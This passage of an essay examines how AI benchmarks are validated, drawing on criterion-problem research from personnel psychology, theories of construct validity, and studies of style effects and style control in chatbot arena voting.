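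Delay is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a model today. The Oxford researchers tested models that were state of the art in late 2024, and developers had released several newer generations by the time the results appeared. Reuters reports that the team plans to repeat the study over time and in other countries. Newer evidence is mixed and comes mainly from tests without real users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 case descriptions to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement in newer ones. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five more recent models, including GPT-5.2, were 63.6% accurate in an exam-style format and 70.1% accurate when the questions resembled patients' messages. None of these results show how much accuracy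 is lost when people consult a current model in conversation.

Defenders of outcomes have a better reply. An outcome study can validate a test, as well as evaluate a model. The SAT, for example, is validated against the college grades of earlier students. AI researchers could likewise use occasional outcome studies to find a quick test that predicts outcomes, then run that test on each new model.

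Chang and colleagues tried something like this by training a language model on their participants' conversations to play the user. On questions the simulator had not seen, its results correlated with those of real people at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8b. They stress the gain of more than 20 points over the untrained simulator. But letting the models answer in their own words, with no simulated user, had already reached 0.49 and 0.61, so the simulator added very little for Llama. The simulator would also need to work for later models to solve the problem of delay, and Chang and colleagues tested it only with the two models whose conversations it had learned from.

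Outcomes also depend on the user's skill, and a good programmer may succeed with a poor model. Random assignment deals with most of this when the aim is to compare models, because each model gets a similar mix of users, but the results may not apply to other groups. Members of the public acting out an illness and Kenyan clinicians need different things from a model, so a trial with one group is weak evidence about the other. Skill also matters less when a model carries out a task with little help, and a test of the model alone then comes closer to measuring the outcome. *AI evaluation with humans* objects that benchmarks already assume too readily that models work with little help, and argues that researchers should move away from comparing AI systems working alone with people working alone.

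For some uses, the outcome is hard to identify. A research idea leads to a project that others can judge once someone has carried it out, but a poem or a conversation with a chatbot may lead to nothing further. A researcher could follow users of a companion chatbot for a year and record their loneliness, sleep or friendships, but choosing among those measures would require a view of what companionship is for, and users may disagree about that. For Reiter's patients, the distress that a badly written text causes is itself an outcome, and researchers would mostly have to ask the patients about it.

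## The case against any single standard

Patients' ratings of how much a text upset them have errors of their own. Some patients play down their distress, and others say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. People who reject any single standard start from this difficulty. Psychologists who study hiring encountered it decades ago and named it the criterion problem.

### The criterion problem

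An employer tests its applicants and a year later compares the scores with supervisors' ratings. If the two disagree, the test may be poor, or the supervisors may be poor judges. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, traces how researchers came to take the second possibility seriously. Early in the twentieth century employers mostly wanted fewer accidents and resignations, so nobody had to search for a criterion. By mid-century, after hundreds of validity studies, researchers began to notice that they had taken far more care over the tests than over the measures they checked them against. One psychologist complained in 1957 that the profession did not know what it was doing, "but we are doing it very carefully". Training grades were a weak substitute for performance on the job, supervisors' ratings were subjective, and sales figures depended partly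 on conditions the worker didn't control.

The criterion problem affects even real outcomes such as sales figures, so judging AI models by outcomes does not avoid it. For example, a team that fixes more bugs after adopting a model may simply have had easier bugs that month.

In the 1980s the US military tried to measure job performance more directly by having service members carry out real tasks while examiners scored them. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) gives results for Marine infantry riflemen. The table shows how consistent scores on some of the tasks were when the Marines repeated them, and how strongly those scores correlated with the aptitude score the Marine Corps used to assign recruits to infantry jobs.

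| Task | Reliability on repeating the task | Correlation with aptitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| First aid | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Live rifle fire | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Hand grenades | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The aptitude score looks useful if the criterion is navigation but nearly worthless if it is shooting. An overall score still requires someone to set the weights. Live fire counted for 25% of the total here, and a different weight would have given the same aptitude test a different validity.

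Like college grades, military training grades were both contaminated and deficient. They came largely from written exams, which reward verbal ability more than the job does, and they could leave out equipment handling.

Like flattery, a company's reputation can distort a user's impression of an AI model if the user knows who made it, and a fast reply can make an answer seem better than it is. An accountant who asks about a foreign country's tax law probably can't tell whether the answer is right, so her impression is unreliable on the point that matters most to her. Her impression also won't reflect failures too rare for her to have seen yet.

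Whether something counts as a contaminant depends on the quality being measured. Messick's example in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader quality that US teaching standards call "mathematical power". Similarly, clear writing is a contaminant when people judge whether a model's answers are accurate, but it is relevant when they judge how well the model teaches. Two people can therefore agree on the facts about how users vote and still disagree about whether the votes are contaminated.

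### When noisy judges make a good benchmark look poor

Disagreement among judges limits how well any test can appear to predict their opinions. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) found an average correlation of 0.52 between different supervisors' ratings of overall job performance. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves than with other raters. So even if a programmer's opinion of a model never changes, her colleagues may not share it.

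More recent estimates are higher for some jobs. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) reports agreement of 0.68 for non-managerial positions and advises researchers not to apply one average to every job. Workers' ratings of themselves agree much less with their supervisors' ratings. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* found a correlation of 0.22 across 115 samples, or 0.34 after statistical correction.

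The effect of such noise follows a simple formula, known as the correction for attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

The true correlation is the one researchers would find if neither measure had any random error. Suppose a benchmark has a true correlation of 0.9 with what users value and a reliability of 0.9, while the users' ratings have a reliability of 0.5, close to the 1996 figure for supervisors. The observed correlation would be the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, or 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5), which is about 0.60. Someone who saw only the 0.60 might conclude that the benchmark misses much of what users care about, although most of the shortfall comes from the users' inconsistency. Even a perfect benchmark could not have a correlation above 0.71 with these ratings.

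Averaging ratings from more judges would reduce the noise. If one judge's rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.91, as long as the judges' errors are independent. The observed correlation would rise from 0.60 to 0.81. Noise is therefore a much smaller problem for an arena that pools thousands of votes on a model than for a manager who asks one trusted colleague.

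Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but the result depends on the reliability they assume. The National Research Council describes an observed correlation of 0.40 between a test and a criterion as nothing unusual. Correcting that figure only for noise in the criterion gives 0.55 if the criterion's reliability is 0.52, and 0.49 if it is 0.68. Anyone who blames a benchmark's weak agreement with users on noise in the users' judgments should first measure how noisy those particular users' judgments are.

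Noise doesn't fully explain the differences between tasks, either. In the Marines' results, the same correction raises the aptitude score's correlation with navigation from 0.51 to 0.60 and its correlation with live fire from 0.13 to only 0.19. The gap between the two correlations hardly changes, so the tasks probably call for different abilities.

### When a shared bias makes a poor benchmark look good

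The formula assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to errors in the criterion. If the same irrelevant feature raises scores on both measures, their agreement will be too high instead of too low.

Suppose users' ratings correlate 0.6 with the quality of a model's answers and 0.6 with their length, and that length is unrelated to quality. Benchmark A has the same two correlations. If the ratings and the benchmark have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 for quality plus 0.6 × 0.6 for length, or 0.72. Half of that agreement comes from length. Benchmark B ignores length and correlates 0.8 with quality, but its correlation with the ratings is only 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. A researcher who used the ratings as the standard would choose A, even though B measures quality better.

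Collecting more ratings would not solve this, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps the ones everybody makes. With enough users for individual errors to cancel out, the correlations would rise to about 0.85 for A and 0.57 for B, so A would still be ahead. The National Research Council therefore considers contamination most serious when the irrelevant factor also correlates with the predictor. Developers who cite a benchmark's agreement with Arena as proof of its validity run this risk.

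In education, a whole class can share a misleading impression of how much it has learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same introductory physics material at Harvard. Students either listened to a polished lecture or worked through problems in small groups with help from the instructor, and the two sets of students swapped methods for the next topic. After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a test. They scored about half a standard deviation higher after the problem-solving class, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. The researchers' explanation is that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture made the subject seem easy.

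A university that judged teaching methods by these students' feelings would have chosen the worse one, and surveying more students would only have made it more confident in that choice. The experiment covered just two class meetings, and a feeling at the end of a class differs from a considered evaluation at the end of term. But the students were neither careless nor badly informed about their own experience, and a user who reads a fluent explanation from an AI model is in much the same position as they were at the lecture.

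### Four accounts of validity

If every criterion can be wrong in these ways, researchers need another way to decide whether a test is valid. Psychologists have proposed several, and each gives impressions a different role.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses qualities that no available criterion fully captures. In one example, researchers check a test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The test involves counting dots on a drawing, while the psychiatrist calls an easygoing patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to think that straightening blotters is a better sample of rigidity than counting dots, even though the psychiatrist's ratings are called the "criterion."

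Cronbach and Meehl propose that researchers set out a network of predictions about the quality a test is meant to measure, which they call a nomological network, and check as many of them as possible. For example, scores on an anxiety test should correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, be higher for patients with anxiety disorders, and be unrelated to social class. No single result establishes whether the test measures anxiety. A prediction may fail because of a flaw in the test, the other measure or the theory, and only further results can show which.

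Too much agreement can also count against a test. Children's reasoning improves with age, but Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age in primary school. By the same logic, a factual accuracy benchmark that matched users' preferences almost exactly would deserve suspicion, since users often can't check the facts.

In this account, impressions are a legitimate standard at first, but better measures eventually replace them. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually a theory of heat explained why the mercury expanded. After that, nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer. Early intelligence tests had a similar history. Researchers first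 valued the Binet scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements, but by 1955, Cronbach and Meehl write, a psychologist would trust a properly administered IQ score of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid.

Few AI benchmarks have earned that kind of trust. Until they do, the thermometer story supports taking experienced users' complaints seriously, but not making their judgment the permanent standard.

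In 1995, Messick broadened this view. He argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, and that judging it means weighing all the evidence together, including correlations with criteria and the social consequences of using the score. He named two threats to validity, contamination and deficiency in the test itself. In one of his examples, some pupils score too high on a reading test because they already know the passage. A benchmark has the same fault when its questions were in a model's training data.

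Messick applies these principles to any summary of consistent behaviour, including ratings and clinical appraisals. An arena rating or an expert's verdict therefore has to meet the same demands as a benchmark score. He requires no particular kind of evidence, so a benchmark could be valid without being compared with users' opinions, if the rest of the case were strong enough.

Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, turned this broad view into a procedure. The person who wants to use a score writes out each step from the score to the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each step, especially the doubtful ones. A company that picks a chatbot because it leads an arena's ranking assumes that a fresh set of votes would give a similar ranking, that the voters' questions resemble its customers' questions, and that people who like an answer on one reading will still like the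 chatbot after a month. The company can check each assumption separately. If it also claims that the chatbot gives safe legal advice, it must assume that advice people like is safe, and votes provide little support for that assumption.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. It therefore recommends studying the process that produces a score instead of collecting correlations with other measures. For practitioner impressions, this means asking what causes them. An experimenter could show people two answers that differ only in accuracy, then two that differ only in tone, and see which difference changes their opinion.

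This is the clearest of the four accounts, but it runs into difficulty when a judgement has more than one cause. Accuracy and tone probably both affect most people's judgement of an answer. The judgement then meets the causal condition for accuracy to some degree, and a buyer still needs to know to what degree. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues) defends a later version that also limits validity to measurement, whereas current guidelines extend it to other interpretations of test scores. On this kind of view, a benchmark could measure mathematical ability well and still be a bad basis for choosing a homework tutor.

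### Which account suits language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's approach is the best available for language models. Borsboom's account requires the attribute to exist, and Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave as if it did. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about a city. Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid the question of whether the attribute exists, but in his view they help little in deciding what "reasoning" means.

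Freiesleben recommends starting with a theory and building the benchmark afterwards. A researcher who wants to measure reasoning would first list the tasks that make it up, such as continuing a sequence or solving a logic puzzle, and the other abilities it should or should not correlate with. The researcher would then build and check a benchmark for each task, combine them into a reasoning score, and test whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. Freiesleben's example uses a theory of human abilities in which reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the models' scores don't fit this pattern, either the benchmarks or the theory must change, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

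In this scheme, ordinary usage helps determine what a word like "reasons" should mean, but users' opinions have no special authority over which models it applies to. Freiesleben begins with a theory of human abilities partly because people who hear that a model "reasons" will assume the same things about it that they would about a person.

Borsboom's side has a good reply, in words Freiesleben himself quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". This is especially true of AI models, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so benchmarks of different abilities will rank them in much the same order. A network that mostly predicts positive correlations would then be easy to satisfy. Experiments are also much easier on models than on people. A researcher can retrain a copy of a model to weaken one skill and see which scores fall, without settling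 whether the model "really" reasons.

Freiesleben answers that if real causes exist, they will produce correlations, so a fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. That justifies rejecting a benchmark whose scores don't fit, but gives much weaker grounds for accepting one because its scores do. Cronbach and Meehl would probably not have objected to the experiments, since they recommended altering people's state and checking whether their test scores changed.

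Followers of Kane can object that many decisions don't depend on what reasoning is. A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence that high scorers fill them in correctly. Freiesleben uses this example and agrees that the firm should check. He also expects Kane's approach to become more useful once people turn from what benchmarks mean to the legal and ethical implications of their scores. But companies and governments already base decisions on benchmark scores, so the approach seems useful now.

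Psychology's record is another reason for caution. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing nomological networks with more pragmatic theories. Freiesleben expects validation to be easier with language models, because a researcher can run the same model on hundreds of tasks, which would exhaust human volunteers.

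### How AI benchmarks fare

By any of these accounts, the evidence behind most published benchmarks is thin. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that just over half offered some evidence of validity. Even that count is generous, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. A network or an argument for a term such as "harmlessness" therefore has no firm definition to start from.

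Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% consisted entirely of invented ones. More than a third reused questions from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which can bring in hidden quirks. For example, AIME, a US mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. About 13% of the benchmarks used human ratings in scoring, and 1.8% relied on them alone. The review ends with papers from 2024, and some practices may have improved since.

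Desai and colleagues tested the scores themselves in September 2026, using a technique psychologists developed in the 1950s, in which researchers measure several qualities by several methods. Suppose a researcher measures honesty and diligence, each by a questionnaire and by coworkers' ratings. The two measures of honesty should agree with each other better than the honesty questionnaire agrees with the diligence questionnaire. If they don't, the results depend more on the method than on the quality. Desai and colleagues adapted this technique to 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose scores hardly separated the models or depended too much on answer formatting.

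Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed well, but benchmarks of different capabilities agreed about as well as benchmarks of the same one. Borsboom's side would predict this for a group of models that differ mainly in general ability, which Desai and colleagues did not adjust for. A developer who reports separate scores for reasoning and knowledge may be reporting nearly the same thing twice.

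Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, since those that supposedly measured the same quality, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a quality can have parts that don't have to go together. For example, the Apgar score, which doctors use to rate newborns, adds up five signs that may vary independently. But a company that reports one bias score has probably told its customers little about how its model would do on another bias benchmark.

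Some of the results show how benchmarks can agree because they share a method rather than because they measure the same quality. Desai and colleagues found that one benchmark's gender questions agreed better with its own race questions than two benchmarks of gender bias agreed with each other, although two measures of the same bias should agree more closely. They also tested whether a shared quality and a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared format had about twice the weight of a shared quality (0.28 against 0.14). When they distinguished only between benchmarks that use an LLM judge and all the others, the format's weight rose to 0.53 and a shared quality no longer predicted any agreement. Benchmarks with LLM judges also ask for free-text answers, so the judge may not be the whole cause. Even so, two benchmarks that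 both use LLM judges can agree without measuring the same quality.

BBQ, a bias benchmark that turned out to behave like a reasoning benchmark, shows how a test can look sensible to anyone who reads it even though it also measures something else. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at noticing missing information.

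Researchers created benchmarks of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) because benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests would reward a model for refusing everything. As predicted, models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues also found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024, so the problems are not confined to older models.

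### Choosing without a single standard

One objection to requiring several kinds of evidence is that it gives everyone an excuse for a poor result. A developer whose model loses a vote can blame contamination, and one whose model fails a trial can say it missed the benefits. Almost any model can also come first on some measure if there are enough of them.

Cronbach and Meehl anticipated a version of this complaint, that their approach would allow claims nobody could refute. They answered that the steps of inference must be explicit and public, and that nobody can keep claiming a test measures a quality if the results keep contradicting the claim. For an AI benchmark, this would mean publishing predictions before collecting the data, so that others could see whether they failed. Its designers might predict, for instance, that the scores will correlate at least 0.5 with experts' blind ratings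 of accuracy, and that they will hardly change when an editor makes the answers longer without adding any facts. The measures should also have different weaknesses, since three that all reward length can agree for that reason alone.

Some decisions need much less than this. Cronbach and Meehl allow that a practical task can supply an unquestionable criterion. If a company sells a storytelling app and wants subscribers to renew, its renewal figures are such a criterion, and its users' enjoyment is close to the product itself. If the same company advertised the app as a way to improve children's reading, it would need evidence from reading tests, however much the children enjoyed the stories.

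For broader purposes, someone has to decide how much each kind of performance matters. Gottfredson concludes that choosing a criterion is ultimately a judgement about what an organisation values. A hospital can use statistics to learn that one model writes kinder messages and another makes fewer dosing errors, but it still has to decide how many more errors it would accept in exchange for kinder messages.

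## Whether votes measure substance or style

An arena voter presses one button for the whole answer, so the rating mixes the answer's accuracy and kindness with its length and appearance. Since 2024, arenas have used statistics to estimate how much presentation affects votes, and adjusting for it changes the rank of many models. It is less clear whether arenas should make this adjustment, because some features that make an answer look good also make it more useful.

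### How style control works

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* For every answer, they counted the tokens (the words and word fragments in which models produce text), headers, lists and pieces of bold text. They then compared the two answers in each vote, one feature at a time:

difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, and the formula gives 20/1020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but the formula gives 20/60, or about 0.33.

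The next step was to standardise the differences, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers on the site. This puts length and bold text on the same scale. Finally, the researchers added the four standardised differences to the Bradley–Terry model. With their estimates from August 2024, it reads:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

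The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. A computer fits the models' strengths and the four style coefficients to the votes together. The style-controlled ranking then uses only the strengths. (AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, has a similar correction for length.)

Suppose models A and B are equally strong and format their answers alike, but A's answer is one standard deviation longer. The log-odds of A winning a vote are 0.249. That gives odds of e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1, so A wins about 56% of the votes. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points, so the extra length adds about 43 points. By the same calculation, a one-standard-deviation increase in lists adds about 5 points, in headers about 4, and in bold text about 3.

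The formatting coefficients are small partly because long answers also tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031. The model divides the association among features that occur together, so none of these coefficients measures the effect of adding a list to an otherwise unchanged answer.

### Which models rose and fell

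The table shows the ranks of some well-known models in August 2024, before and after LMSYS adjusted for all four features. Models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

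The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had been level with much larger models but fell below most of them. Claude's rise matched the anecdotes that prompted the analysis. LMSYS also describes Llama-3.1-405B as rising substantially, but the model kept its overall rank and gained one place on hard prompts.

The rankings also depended on which features the researchers adjusted for. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when they adjusted only for length, but to 8th when they adjusted only for formatting. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 10th to 8th with the length adjustment and fell to 13th with the formatting adjustment. With both adjustments, it stayed 10th.

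In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model labeled the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Once the researchers accounted for which models had written the answers and for the answers' other features, the coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, which are small compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the 64% therefore probably reflects which models tend to write cheerfully. The coefficient for emoji was almost zero. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

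### What arenas adjust for now

Since mid-2025, Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default for ordinary text conversations. Style affected votes differently for models that search the web, so in August 2025 Arena returned that ranking to ratings without style control while it studied the difference, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena has since used the same technique for influences other than style. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each preference to its rating model.

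SEAL Showdown, a ranking that the data company Scale AI launched in September 2025, collects votes inside a chat application. While users are talking to one model, the application offers them a second answer from another, with both models' names hidden. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale adjusts for length, formatting, loading time and which model was already in the conversation.

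Scale AI treated loading time as a style factor and found that users tended to prefer the slower answer. It suggests that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. They may sometimes be right, because some models take time to work through a problem before answering, and Scale found that this helped on harder questions. When Scale adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that works this way fell from second to seventh. The adjustment may have removed the effect of a mistaken preference for slower answers, a real benefit of thinking, or some of each.

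OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often sent Scale plain text, so its application couldn't display their answers with headings and bold type. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. The adjustment seems fair if o3 formats its answers properly elsewhere, but a customer who gets the same plain text through the same connection would have reason to rate it lower.

### A confounder or part of quality

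A confounder sways votes without making the answer better. An answer's position on the screen is a confounder, since being on the left makes no answer more useful. Tone, however, can be part of what makes an answer good. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time in the data they studied, and suggest that this happened when people made requests such as "Roast me". Someone who asks for insults and gets a polite summary has received a worse answer, so correcting for tone would remove some of the credit that the better model deserves.

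Length is harder to classify because it has several causes. A worked explanation makes an answer to a mathematics problem both longer and better. LMSYS gives this as an example of what its analysis cannot account for. Refusals are usually short, and voters who wanted help will reject them for their substance, but each such vote also raises the estimated effect of length. Even if voters cared only about completeness, the length coefficient would still be positive, and adjusting for length would take away points that a thorough model had earned.

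In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In comparisons between shorter answers, a standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6% between longer answers. This fits the idea that voters mainly object to answers too short to be complete, although a simple preference for length could also weaken as answers get longer.

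Their results for formatting are mixed. Code blocks, which set program text apart in its own box, went with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. Voters who simply liked the look of formatted text would probably have rewarded it in both. Bold text, however, went with more wins in eight of nine kinds of task, which looks more like a general preference. (These comparisons are exploratory, because the researchers sorted the requests by keyword and could not classify about a third of them.)

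Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. After controlling for the other measured features, it was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when the user had sent one message, but only 3% higher odds when the user had sent two or more. Users who have seen how a model handles a correction may rely less on bold text when judging it. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the people and questions in the two groups differ too.

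Experimental evidence suggests that layout can help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues improved what people remembered and could apply. Those participants were studying teaching materials, not choosing between answers. Still, it would be strange to dismiss headings as a distraction for voters if they help students learn. Polish can also mislead. The Harvard physics students felt they had learned more from a fluent lecture but scored lower on the test.

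Adjustment can also remove too little. On Compar:IA, answers with one standard deviation more vocabulary variety had 17% higher odds of winning, compared with 11% for bold text. The features that LMSYS and Scale describe include neither vocabulary nor a confident manner, which can hide errors, so a model that gains votes through either keeps them in a "style-controlled" ranking. Treating the adjusted rating as a measure of pure substance assumes that the adjustment covers every important style feature.

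One way to check an adjustment is to see whether it brings the ranking closer to capability benchmarks. In the French data, the adjustment did not bring them closer. The table shows rank correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These two measures have the most models in common with Compar:IA.

| Ranking | Epoch Capabilities Index (38 models) | GPQA Diamond (32 models) |
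|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | 0.717 | 0.753 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.703 | 0.741 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.635 | 0.664 |

The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation between votes and benchmark scores on all seven benchmarks compared, but each change was small enough to be chance. Even a clear fall would not prove that the adjustment had removed merit. If newer models both format more and score higher on benchmarks, formatting would help identify the capable models even if it didn't help readers. The comparison still counts against a confident claim that adjusted votes measure capability better.

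Supporters of style control often argue less formally that the adjusted ranking looks right. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, turning on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, which many users would find more believable. But this argument uses practitioners' impressions to validate the correction. If their impressions of GPT-5.3 are good enough to show that the votes were wrong, those impressions are the actual criterion, and the votes add little. And if the impressions come partly from benchmark scores, the argument is circular for anyone who wanted to use votes to check the benchmarks.

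Which rating is more useful sometimes depends on how the reader of a ranking plans to use the model. A company that will instruct its model to answer in two plain sentences doesn't need to know whether voters like headings, so the adjusted rating is probably the better guide. Someone who will use the same model as it comes should care more about the raw rating. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both ratings side by side. Readers can then see from a large gap that the model's position depends heavily on how much presentation should count.

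Arena now accepts much of the case for style. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", Arena wrote in July 2026, when it introduced an optional ranking that accounts for factual errors directly. An automated system extracts claims from a sample of answers, checks them on the web and estimates how likely each is to be true. These results count for 25% of the ranking and people's votes for the rest. This is a more precise remedy for false statements in well-presented answers, because it doesn't penalize a correct answer for having good headings. It doesn't address padding or flattery, which need not contain any false claims.

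### Rewriting the same answer

An experiment could show whether style itself changes votes. Editors would write a plain and a formatted version of each of a set of real answers, with the same claims in the same order. The site would randomly choose which version to show each voter. If the formatted versions won more often, the formatting would be the cause.

Even if formatting wins votes, it may not help readers. Researchers could test this by asking people a question that the answer should help them with, such as which of two medicines is safe to take with alcohol. If readers of the formatted version answered correctly more often, the extra votes would reflect a real benefit. If they did no better, or took longer to find what they needed, there would be a good case for removing the effect of formatting on the votes.

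Length is harder to test this way. Making an answer longer without changing its content means padding it, so the experiment would show whether voters like padding, but not how much of the ordinary length effect comes from useful detail. To measure that, researchers would also need a version with some of the detail removed, and someone would have to judge which details mattered.

Researchers have run several experiments of roughly this kind, mostly outside arenas. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and used GPT-4o to produce pairs of answers that differed in length, structure or jargon. It also studied vagueness and flattery. For these features, it compared people's choices with those of LLM judges and of reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The automated judges preferred vague answers considerably more often than people did,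 and reward models also favoured jargon more than people did. A style correction estimated from automated judgements could therefore be badly wrong for human ones.

Tone had little effect in *Mind the Style* (2026), which compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one. People rated the friendly version 6.16 for helpfulness on average and the direct version 5.98, a difference that could easily be chance. How natural the chatbots seemed and how much people liked them did not differ significantly either. This suggests caution about the 64% that cheerful answers won on Arena. However, the two chatbots had separate groups of users, and people may notice a difference in tone more when they see two answers side by side.

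Two studies of scientific writing found some preference for text that a language model had polished. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred an abstract written by a person and edited by a model, while 27–28% chose each of the other two, one written entirely by a person and the other entirely by a model. Participants praised the edited version's organisation. If polish alone explained the preference, the abstract written entirely by a model should have done about as well. The preference came mostly from one experimental condition, so it may not generalise. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also preferred the model-improved versions of texts, most strongly for clarity and excitement, but for many texts they had no clear preference.

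In both studies, the model may have changed more than the style. A model that rewrites a paragraph to be clearer can also drop a qualification or add a claim. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, that asking for one change of style can cause others. None of these experiments had ordinary arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such trials in September 2026.

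### How much of a choice researchers can predict

If researchers could measure everything in an answer that mattered to voters, they could predict most votes. Prolific, a company that sells access to human raters, has tried to do this in its HUMAINE project. Participants in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models and choose the better one. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes that picked a winner, up to June 2026.

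Prolific measured each conversation's length, structure, hedging and flattery, and had language models score its quality. A program using these measures predicted the winner about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An LLM judge that read both answers, and in some runs the person's earlier explanations, changed the figure by only about a percentage point. Prolific also asked a model to explain people's choices and turned its explanations into new features, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation. The model's explanations sounded convincing, but predictions became slightly worse when a model scored those features without knowing which answer had won.

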